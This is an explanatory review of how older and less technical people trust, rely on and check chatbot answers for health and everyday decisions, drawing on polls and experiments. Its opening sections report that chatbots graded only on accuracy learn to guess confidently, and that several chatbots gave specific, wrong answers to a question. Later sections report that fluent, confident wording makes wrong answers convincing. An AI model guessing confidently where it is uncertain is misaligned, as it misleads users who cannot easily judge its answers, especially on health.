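# How older and less technical people rely on chatbots for everyday decisions

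## What trust, reliance and checking mean, and how they are measured

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. People now ask chatbots everyday questions that they once took to a search engine, a relative or a professional, such as whether a stomach pain can wait until Monday, why the dog has stopped eating, how to stop a tap dripping, or what a letter from a foreign tax office means. Some of these people are older, and some, of any age, know little about computers. Researchers worry about both groups because a person who cannot easily judge an answer may act on a wrong one or reject a good one.

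Researchers treat trust, reliance and checking as separate things, although people don't clearly distinguish them in ordinary speech. A person can show a lot of one and little of another.

### How a chatbot comes to state something false

A large language model writes an answer one word at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the question and the answer so far, and adds one of those words. The probabilities come from a first round of training, called pretraining, on a huge collection of text. Later rounds push the model towards answers that people rate as correct and helpful. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer.

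Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur constantly. But if a stranger's birthday appears only once in the text, or never, the model has no pattern to work it out from, and it completes a sentence like "She was born on" with a plausible date. For a simplified setting, they prove a lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because they appear many times in the text.

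Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual quality tests hinder this because most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when uncertain. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where students may gain marks by guessing wildly instead of leaving a blank. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, they got three different answers, all specific and all wrong, including the name of an investment fund.

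Well-written answers are poor evidence of accuracy, because models learn to write well much more successfully than they learn facts. A fluent error is a statement that is clear, confident and well formed, but wrong or incomplete.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

The standard definitions come from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as a pilot leaving the autopilot on or a patient taking a tablet.

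Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a woman who has had good recipes from a chatbot for a year believes that its answers are mostly accurate. She feels that she can count on it, which is trust. When she asks whether she may take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets, she intends to follow the answer, but she relies on the chatbot only if she does follow it. Lee and See mention workload, self-confidence, lack of time, and effort that outweighs the benefit as factors that can interfere. Any of these can also lead people to rely on a chatbot they don't trust. A man who thinks little of chatbots may still do what one recommends because the surgery is shut and he has nobody else to ask.

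Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also describe two other properties, resolution and specificity, which matter a lot for a chatbot because it will answer questions on any subject. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so a person who trusts a very good system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally on recipes and on drug interactions has low specificity, even if their average level of trust is about right.

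Checking means comparing an answer with another source or person before acting on it. Like reliance, checking is a behaviour, but a person can check an answer, find it sound and then rely on it, and a person who distrusts the chatbot may ignore the answer without checking it.

### Two error rates and a worked example

Reliance can fail in two directions, and each has its own rate:

- Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
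- Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. User A accepts them all. User B is wary and rejects 34, of which 30 were right and 4 were wrong. User B then works out those 34 cases alone, and gets 15 of the 30 right and 2 of the 4.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
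| Overreliance | 100% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 33% |
| Cases right in the end | 90 | 77 |
| Cost if every mistake costs 1 | 10 | 23 |
| Cost if mistakes cost 50 where the chatbot was wrong and 1 where it was right | 500 | 415 |

B gets 77 cases right, 60 by accepting the chatbot's answer and 17 by working alone. A gets more right without using any judgement. B's wariness has some value, since B rejects 40% of the wrong answers and only 33% of the right ones, but the difference is small, and B ends up getting 15 cases wrong that the chatbot had answered correctly.

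The comparison changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that when the chatbot is wrong, a mistake means staying at home with a serious illness and scores 50 for harm, and that when it is right, a mistake means an unnecessary trip to the pharmacist and scores 1. A makes ten serious mistakes and no minor ones, for a total of 500. B makes eight serious mistakes, six by accepting a wrong answer and two by rejecting one and then going wrong alone, which add up to 400. Fifteen minor mistakes bring B's total to 415. B is now the better user, though still less often right. This holds only if a serious mistake is more than 7.5 times as harmful as a minor one; below that, A is the better user.

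So neither a low overreliance rate nor a high score by itself makes someone a good user of a chatbot. Stakes vary from question to question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false figure for how much a lift can carry. Being better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones would help at any stakes. A person who rejected exactly the ten wrong answers, and got half of those questions right alone, would finish with 95 right and a cost of 250.

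### What researchers record, and what it leaves out

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured trust in chatbots for health information by having people rate 11 statements from 1 to 5, including whether the tools are honest and whether they are effective. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used four statements and a seven-point scale. These ratings measure attitudes, but not whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Asking people how well they judge has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions, and they acknowledge that this measures certainty rather than the quality of the decisions.

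Questions about intention are closer to behaviour. Some of the 11 statements are about intention, such as whether the person would feel comfortable acting on the information. But an imagined decision has no consequences, and it leaves out everything that Lee and See list between intention and action.

The remaining method is to watch what people do. In the usual experiment a participant answers a question, sees the computer's advice and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them used some version of this two-step design. Researchers then compute several figures from the answers:

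- Accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. User A scores 90% without any judgement, so accuracy alone cannot separate a careful user from a lucky one.
- Agreement is the share of final answers that match the advice. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out, it does not distinguish relying on the advice from reaching the same conclusion independently.
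- The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the computer's. It shows influence, but a switch from wrong to right counts the same as a switch from right to wrong.

User B's behaviour produces very different percentages depending on the measure. B accepted 66 answers. B also rejected 15 right answers from the chatbot but then reached the right answer alone. If each question has only one right answer, those 15 also match the chatbot's, and agreement is at least 81%. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, researchers look only at the advice and the final answer, and count any wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. Scored this way, B's overreliance is 80% instead of 60%, and underreliance is 17% instead of 33%. The formulas in the review's appendix use a different denominator, the number of decisions on which the person and the computer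 initially disagreed. Readers can compare percentages from different studies only after checking how each team calculated them.

Two newer measures avoid part of the problem by using the participant's first answer. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which participants change to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures require a first answer, so they suit laboratory studies better than everyday use, where people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

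Chatbots make trust, reliance and checking harder to measure. Most of the measures date from systems that gave a single verdict, such as "approve the loan", which a person could accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation has no single point where this happens. Someone with a cough may ask five follow-up questions, take the advice about fluids, ignore the advice about cough syrup, and end up with a different idea of what the illness is. One answer may also be partly right and partly wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues propose recording which parts people adopt and how this changes during the conversation, and judging reliance by its outcome, if necessary days or weeks later. But outcomes also depend on luck, and if a rash clears up after bad advice, nobody records an error.

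Researchers can also measure checking by either asking people or observing them. Earlier experimenters asked participants whether they had looked anything up, while Yazan and colleagues had their participants install a browser extension that logged the web addresses they visited. A log does not depend on memory or honesty, but it does not show whether a person read the page, and it misses offline checks such as phoning a daughter or reading the leaflet in the medicine box. Those may well be the most important checks for people who seldom go online.

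In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, and the tasks included identifying birds and judging hotel reviews. These participants had little to lose from a wrong answer and were comfortable enough online to find the work.

### How researchers score digital, AI and eHealth literacy

Digital literacy is the ability to find, judge and use information with computers and phones. AI literacy is knowing what AI systems do, where they fail and how to use their answers. *Comparison of eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) and Digital Health Literacy Instrument (DHLI)* (2023) traces the term "eHealth literacy" to Norman and Skinner, who defined it in 2006 as the ability to find, understand and appraise health information from electronic sources and apply it to a health problem.

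Norman and Skinner also devised the eHealth Literacy Scale, or eHEALS, which *Research progress on digital health literacy of older adults* (2022) describes as the most widely used instrument of its kind. People rate their own knowledge and comfort, and no item tests what they can do. The scale has high internal consistency, meaning that a person who scores high on one item tends to score high on the others, but it could still be consistently measuring the wrong thing. In *Does the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) Measure What it Intends to Measure?*, van der Vaart and colleagues (2011) concluded from two Dutch samples that it was not a valid measure of eHealth literacy. *A Psychometric Analysis of the Italian Version of the eHealth Literacy Scale* (2017) notes that eHEALS scores in the Dutch work showed no association with performance on an actual internet test. The Italian researchers still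 see value in the scale, but they suggest that it may be more realistic to call it a measure of self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability.

AI literacy scores also divide into self-ratings and tests. Yazan and colleagues found no existing measure of skill with chatbots, so they adapted an older web questionnaire and asked people to rate their familiarity with seven AI-related items from "none" to "fully". Zhou and colleagues also asked for self-rated familiarity, but added two questions with right and wrong answers, one on what a large language model is and one on how to approach the information it gives. In their study, test scores were related to how far people's trust changed when they were given information about risks, but self-rated familiarity was not. Among participants who saw only a generic disclaimer, those with the lowest test scores trusted chatbots most and felt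 surest about when to rely on them.

Such gaps arise partly because people need some of a skill to rate their own level accurately. Someone who has never noticed a chatbot's mistake has little reason to give themselves a low rating, while a cautious person who copes well may do so out of modesty. People who use chatbots often become familiar with them, whether or not they learn where the answers go wrong. Objective tests avoid these problems, but a test with two questions allows only three scores, and one lucky guess moves someone up a whole step.

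### Why "older" and "less technical" overlap only in part

Studies in this field define an older adult as anyone above a set age, which may be 50, 60 or 65. A person who is 50 in 2026 has probably used computers for most of their working life, while a person who is 85 was already 65 in 2006, the year before the first iPhone. A less technical user is someone of any age who scores low on digital or AI literacy, or who rates their own literacy as low.

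Literacy scores tend to fall with age, but the link is weak. Yazan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between age and self-rated chatbot literacy among 199 people aged 19 to 78, which means age accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. *Relationship Between Levels of Digital Health Literacy* (2020), a study from Taiwan, reports that scores fell with age and rose with education and internet use, with similarly weak correlations of around 0.20. In the two Dutch samples, the link between age and eHEALS was not statistically significant.

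The link between age and self-rated digital ability also depends on what a survey asks. In a survey of medical outpatients, *Differences in the Level of Electronic Health Literacy Between Users and Nonusers* (2019), age had a moderate negative correlation with digital confidence but only a weak one with digital familiarity. Some older people may therefore rate themselves as less technical because they lack confidence rather than skill.

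These weak correlations probably understate the overlap in the whole population. Yazan and colleagues recruited online and expected participants to install a browser extension, which would have turned away many of the least technical people of any age, perhaps especially the oldest. Zhou and colleagues also recruited online, and only 24 of their 500 participants were 65 or older.

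## What older and less technical people ask chatbots, and how far they say they trust them

National polls reach many people whom online experiments miss, and several report results for older adults separately. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults across the United States in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that 23% of people aged 65 and over ever use chatbots, against 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 66% of adults under 30. Only 7% of people aged 65 and over use one every day. The share of this age group using chatbots at all was 12% in 2024, when the question was slightly different.

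Pollsters seldom measure technical skill alongside chatbot use. They record education and income, which correlate somewhat with skill, but a retired teacher may know much less about computers than a young builder.

### Why estimates of use run from 7% to 80%

The lowest estimate for older adults comes from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), which covers people aged 16 to 74 in the EU and counts only generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or other content. The highest comes from AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), AI of any kind counts, and one woman began her account of using it with her Netflix recommendations. Four other surveys fall in between or near the bottom:

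- the University of Michigan's poll of 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97 in February 2025, online and by phone, published as the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*
- NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organisation at the University of Chicago that polled 1,090 American adults in November 2025
- a survey of 3,510 adults in Great Britain in June 2026 by the Office for National Statistics, or ONS
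- a survey of 30,698 UK adults between November 2025 and March 2026 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026)

| Source | Age group | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | 65–74 | Generative AI, last 3 months | 7% |
| DSIT | 85+ | Generative AI, last 3 months | 8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 65+ | Chatbots, ever | 23% |
| ONS | 70+ | Any AI, knowingly, last 12 months | 34% |
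| NORC | 60+ | "AI" for personal activities, at least occasionally | 50% |
| National Poll on Healthy Aging | 50+ | AI that people speak or type to, ever | 55% |
| AARP | 50+ | Any form of AI, ever | about 80% |

Different age limits and time periods explain some of the spread in survey results, but the definition of AI probably matters more. The Michigan question covered voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri as well as chatbots, so a person who asks a smart speaker for a song counts as a user. Half of the respondents had used a voice assistant in the past year, but only about a quarter had used a chatbot, a share reasonably close to what Pew found a year later.

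People also use AI without noticing. In the Pew survey, 38% of people aged 65 and over said they read the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results, compared with 23% who use chatbots. Another 14% weren't sure whether they read the summaries. Someone who asks Google about a rash may get a generated answer and still tell a pollster in good faith that they never use AI.

How a survey reaches people matters most for the oldest age groups. DSIT found that only 46% of people aged 85 and over had used the internet in the previous three months, and an online panel cannot reach the rest. The department therefore posted paper questionnaires to some homes, including those where it expected every resident to be 65 or over. For *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, interviewers spoke face to face with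 some of the 7,533 adults surveyed. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026), which draws on the same research, reports that 83% of adults without home internet are 65 or over, and that 42% of adults without it have asked someone else to do something online for them. If a daughter puts her father's question to ChatGPT, a poll will probably not count him as a user, although he may act on the answer.

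Use also rises with education. In the EU, 49% of people with a high level of formal education had used generative AI, compared with 22% of those with little or none. Age explains part of this gap, since older people on average spent fewer years in education. Euronews (2026) reports that people in the highest-income households are the main users in 22 EU countries. When Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason, 64% said they felt no need and 14% said they weren't sure how to use the tools. That 14% is the closest these statistics come to a direct count of less technical people. All these figures cover the United States, the UK and the EU, and habits in Asia may differ.

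### Health questions

Pollsters ask about health more than any other subject. In the Michigan poll, 14% of people aged 50 and over had used AI for health information. A year later, in February 2026, AARP polled 1,031 people aged 50 and over and found that 41% of those who use AI had asked it a health question. Michigan's 14% is a share of all respondents. Among the 55% who had used AI, the share is about 25%. The remaining gap could be explained by a year of growth and the many voice-assistant users in the Michigan poll.

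In the Pew survey, 11% of people aged 65 and over get medical advice from chatbots, compared with 27% of adults under 30. The same recalculation, as a share of chatbot users, gives roughly 48% for the older group and 41% for the younger one. Older adults are much less likely to use a chatbot at all, but those who do seem at least as likely to ask it about their health. They are less likely to use it for fun or entertainment: about 30% of users aged 65 and over do so, compared with half of those under 30.

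KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults of all ages in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year. 27% had looked up symptoms or conditions, 19% had asked for an explanation of tests or diagnoses, and 16% for help deciding whether to see a doctor. Adults under 30 were more likely to have asked about mental health than those aged 50 and over (28% compared with 8%).

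In a second poll, of 2,480 adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The share was around three in ten across income and education groups, whereas AI use in general varies much more between these groups.

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a survey of more than 5,500 adults that Gallup and West Health conducted in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, 58% about physical symptoms and 46% about the side effects of medicines.

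British estimates are lower. The Independent's *Many seek health advice from AI chatbots and social media* (2025) reports that 9% of men and 7% of women in England use chatbots for health advice, based on a poll for the patients' body Healthwatch England. Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice* covers a King's College London survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026. The survey used an online panel, so it probably overstates use among the oldest.

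Older people are also less willing to give AI their health records than to ask it questions. In AARP's February survey, only 11% of AI users aged 50 and over had shared personal health documents such as test results, and 69% of all respondents, including those who don't use AI, were not comfortable doing so. The most common reason, which 63% gave, was that they would rather have a doctor explain their health to them.

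### Everyday questions beyond health

Older adults use AI more for other things than for health. In the Michigan poll, 37% had used it for entertainment, 30% for information on other subjects, 12% for social connection and 9% for planning something such as a trip. Voice assistants probably account for much of the entertainment use. In the Pew survey, which counted only chatbots, 20% of people 65 and over used them to search for information, by far the most common use, while 8% got news from them and 2% got emotional support.

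The label "information" is too broad to show what people ask, but a small qualitative study gives examples. For AARP's *Applied AgeTech in Real Life* (2026), 19 people aged 50 and over kept an online diary for three days in May 2026, and researchers then interviewed 12 of them. Charles, who is 80 or over, asked an AI tool what he should find out from firms bidding to install a heat pump. He printed the list, handed it to the technician, and later had the AI review the bids and recommend one. Denny, also 80 or over, now goes to Gemini before Google when something looks suspicious. Carrie, who is between 50 and 64, followed an AI-written script on the phone to her internet provider and cut her bill from $90 a month to $30. Carolyn, who has rheumatoid arthritis in her fingers, likes that she can speak her questions when she doesn't want to type.

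Nineteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. One of them, Charles, let AI advise him on an expensive purchase but refuses to use it for his own or his wife's health, where, he said, "I can't risk it being wrong." His trust has what Lee and See call high specificity, meaning that he ties it to particular functions.

Numbers for translation, repairs and pets are scarce. In AARP's January report, 74% of adults aged 50 and over were interested in AI translation, the highest figure for any application, but this measures interest rather than use. The polls give no figure for how many people ask a chatbot about a sick animal or a broken boiler.

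### Why people ask a chatbot and not a doctor

Among people in KFF's March poll who had used AI for health, the most common major reason was wanting quick information (65%). Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable searching privately (36%), cost (19%), and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (18%).

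These last two reasons were more common among younger and poorer people. Among users under 30, 38% cited lack of a provider or an appointment and 29% cited cost, compared with 6% and 12% of those aged 50 and over. KFF points out that younger adults are more often uninsured. Among users of any age with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. Raynes and Maese found an even larger difference by income. In households earning under $24,000, 32% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. Their survey also found reasons that had little to do with money. About a fifth of recent users had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, and The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that about four in ten wanted help outside normal business hours.

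In the UK, where most people don't pay to see a doctor, some people turn to chatbots because of long waits rather than cost. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) quotes one patient who went to ChatGPT because the earliest appointment was 12 days away, and another who gave up on the NHS 111 advice line and typed their age and weight into a chatbot instead. Health Tech World's *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI* (2026) reports that one in four of the King's College respondents who had used chatbots for health advice gave long waiting lists as a reason. In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 2,100 UK adults, 21% said an advantage of using AI tools for health information was being able to ask questions without feeling judged, while 39% saw no advantage.

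### How far people say they trust the answers

In the Michigan poll, 46% of people aged 50 and over had very little or no trust in information from AI, 49% had some, and 4% had a lot. A year earlier, *Most older adults don't trust AI-generated health information*, from the same university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, reported that 74% of 3,379 people aged 50 and over would have very little or no trust in AI-generated health information. The two figures don't show that distrust fell, because the 2024 question was hypothetical and concerned only health, while the 2025 question concerned AI information in general.

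Question wording matters just as much among people who use AI for health. KFF found that 69% of those who had used it for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information. In the Gallup survey, 33% of recent users trusted it, 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it and 34% distrusted it. Gallup offered a middle answer, so a person with lukewarm trust may pick "a fair amount" in KFF's survey and "neither" in Gallup's. Only 4% of Gallup's recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of what they got.

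Trust also depends on the subject. In June 2024 KFF asked American adults how far they trusted chatbots to provide reliable information on four topics. A majority (54%) had at least a fair amount of trust in them on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, compared with 48% on technology, 29% on health and 19% on politics. People may think chatbots are better at recipes than at medicine, or they may care less if a recipe fails. The survey question doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also grouped cooking with home maintenance, where bad advice can be fatal if it concerns something like a gas boiler.

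Age alone predicts trust poorly. NORC found that 50% of people aged 60 and over had some or a lot of trust, compared with 55% of those under 30 and 42% of those aged 30 to 44, the lowest figure. In an ONS survey of Great Britain, people aged 70 and over were the most likely to say they would trust AI to carry out medical diagnoses and treatment decisions (29%, against 13% of those aged 16 to 29). Yet two thirds of this oldest group had not knowingly used AI in the past year, and only 16% thought it would benefit them. ONS showed respondents a definition of AI that included medical diagnostic tools, so many of them may have had in mind a hospital system overseen by a doctor rather than a chatbot.

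In the Michigan poll, people in fair or poor physical health trusted AI information less than healthier people did, and 57% of them doubted they could recognise its errors, compared with 49% of the healthier group. Among UK adults of all ages, 59% of disabled people could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of others, though disabled people are also older on average.

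Half of all respondents in the Michigan poll were not confident that they could spot incorrect information from AI. In KFF's 2024 poll, 70% of people aged 65 and over lacked that confidence. Older adults are more confident about using the internet generally. In an April 2026 AARP survey of 1,077 people aged 50 and over, 93% felt confident that they could find health information online. Confidence was lower for tasks that require judgement, such as identifying scams, which 88% of those aged 50 to 64 felt able to do, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over.

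### Why users trust AI more than non-users do

The largest differences in trust are between people who use AI and people who don't. In the Michigan poll, 70% of users aged 50 and over had at least some trust, against 34% of non-users. KFF's March figures were 69% for people who had used AI for physical health and 18% for everyone else. In NORC's poll, trust was 20% among people who never use AI and 80% among daily users.

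This gap accounts for much of what looks like an effect of education. NORC's figures imply that about 68% of all users had some or a lot of trust. Suppose that this rate, and the 20% for people who never use AI, held in every group, so that groups differed only in how many of their members use AI:

| Group in NORC's poll | Use AI personally | Expected trust | Actual trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 50% | 44% | 41% |
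| Some college | 60% | 49% | 48% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 78% | 58% | 61% |
| Aged 60 and over | 50% | 44% | 50% |

Differences in AI use alone would account for about two thirds of the 20-point gap in trust between the least and most educated groups. Trust among people aged 60 and over was six points higher than expected from their low use, but in a poll of this size that difference may be chance.

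The arithmetic doesn't show whether trust or use comes first. Using chatbots may build trust. Alternatively, people who already trust chatbots may start using them sooner, and those disappointed by the early answers may stop, leaving mostly satisfied users. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* says that trust and use reinforce each other, but a poll that questions each person only once can't establish that either.

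If experience with chatbots strongly increased trust in them, trust in the whole population should rise as use spreads. KFF's polls allow a rough check. In 2024, 29% of adults trusted chatbots on health. Combining users and non-users in the March 2026 poll gives about 33%. Monthly use for health rose by 12 percentage points over roughly the same period. If each new user had moved from the non-users' level of trust to the users' level, overall trust would have risen by about six points, but it rose by about four. The 2026 poll alone has a margin of error of three points, so the figures fit either explanation. Settling the matter would take a study that follows the same people from before their first question, or one that gives chatbots to some non-users at random and compares them with the rest.

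Users' higher trust in AI is not evidence that they judge its answers well. Users are also more confident that they can spot errors. In the Michigan poll, 57% of them thought they could identify incorrect AI information, compared with 41% of non-users. But when Ofcom tested UK adults, 17% felt confident about judging accuracy online and then took a fake social media profile for a genuine one. In the disclaimer-only group of Zhou and colleagues' online study, people with lower AI literacy tended to have higher trust, whereas in NORC's national sample the least educated people trusted AI least. Both results can be true because education is different from AI literacy, and a national sample includes many people who have never tried AI.

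## Why fluent wrong answers are believed

In the Michigan poll, half of people aged 50 and over doubted that they could spot wrong information from AI. Experiments suggest that both they and younger people have good reason for this doubt.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested lay readers with medical answers from doctors and an AI model. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answer them too. Four doctors judged each AI answer, and the researchers used these verdicts to class 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then recruited three groups of 100 people online. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer drawn from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

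The first group guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than tossing a coin, but they rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The second group didn't know where the answers came from and rated their quality:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
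| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

In the study, readers trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. They rated the low-accuracy answers slightly lower than the high-accuracy ones, so they may have noticed a difference. But the study mainly compared AI with doctors, and it is unclear whether this small gap is more than chance. "Low accuracy" also includes answers that most of the doctors marked "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than false.

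The participants were mostly between 18 and 49, and they imagined themselves as patients. Chatbots have also become far more accurate since GPT-3, but that doesn't make their remaining wrong answers any easier to recognise.

### Ease of reading

People tend to take a statement that is easy to process as a sign that it is true. Psychologists mostly study this through repetition. People find a claim easier to read the second time and rate it as truer, a pattern known as the illusory truth effect. *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* measures the effect in three surveys with 8,730 Americans in 2018. Respondents rated eight political headlines and, about two weeks later, rated 16, including the first eight. Having seen a false headline once before raised its rating by 0.05 points on a four-point scale among people aged 18 to 29, and by 0.15 points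 among those aged 60 and over.

A chatbot's answer is usually easy to read because the prose is smooth, not because the reader has seen it before, so the headline research supports this explanation only indirectly. Shekar and colleagues' data do fit it. Their second group rated how well they understood each answer, giving AI answers about 4.5 out of 5 and doctors' answers just under 4. The AI answers were not significantly shorter, and their scores on a standard readability formula were not significantly different. But such formulas measure the length of words and sentences, not typing errors or muddled order. One HealthTap doctor's advice on taping an athlete's fingers was full of misspellings, while the AI answers were tidy whether or not they were accurate.

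Tidy prose is some evidence of a person's care, since someone who has checked the spelling may have checked the facts too. But the tidiness of a language model's prose is almost unrelated to its accuracy.

### Length and confident wording

Users normally see a language model's answer but not the probability the model assigned to it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with readers' impressions. They showed 301 Americans, aged 18 to 79 with a median age of 34, exam and trivia questions with answers and explanations from one of three models. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

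Steyvers and colleagues then measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Most of the useful information in the models' calculations about which answers were doubtful therefore didn't reach readers.

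In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a statement of confidence in about nine words. Readers believed the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare answers. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, which is practically the same.

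Readers also thought an answer was much less likely to be right when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". This is sensible, but it misleads people if the model sounds sure regardless of how likely it is to be right. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

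However, their own final answers did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so doubting an answer didn't give them a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, 82% of their final answers agreed with the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Some of their reliance on wrong answers was therefore reasonable.

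The researchers also chose questions on which the models were often unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual performance would look overconfident on these questions. That may explain part of the excess confidence, but not why longer answers seemed more convincing.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found a much smaller effect of tone. They asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 chatbot replies about five health problems. The researchers judged ten of the replies right and five wrong. Some were worded confidently and others tentatively. On a seven-point scale of how confident the chatbot sounded, the wrong replies scored between 3.9 and 4.3 and the right ones between 4.8 and 5.9, regardless of wording. Participants seem to have thought the chatbot sounded confident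 when they found its advice sensible.

The two results are compatible because the hedges were very different. One of Denecke and Gabarron's "tentative" replies said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which most people would hear as reassurance. Steyvers and colleagues' unsure explanations opened by plainly admitting that the chatbot didn't know. Readers may overlook a "probably" in the middle of a sentence but notice an admission like that at the start.

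### A warm or human-like manner

A chatbot's presentation can also change how accurate it seems. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) had 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77 put 20 prepared questions to a simulated chatbot. The questions covered cooking, careers, travel, illnesses and medicines. Everybody read the answers, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The voice made the system seem more human and its answers more accurate, although the text was the same. The effect was about equally strong at every age.

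This matters for people who speak to a chatbot because typing is difficult, like the woman with arthritis in AARP's diary study. Extra trust does no harm when the answer is right, but in their study of chatbot warmth, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more did worse on the questions it got wrong.

### Agreement with what the reader already thinks

A wrong answer is especially convincing if the reader would have given it too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberately hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the chatbot gave no sources or explanation, participants agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident after wrong answers and spent less time on them. The researchers attribute this to their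 choice of questions and don't expect it to hold generally. But it shows that when a chatbot repeats a common misconception, people who share it accept the answer quickly.

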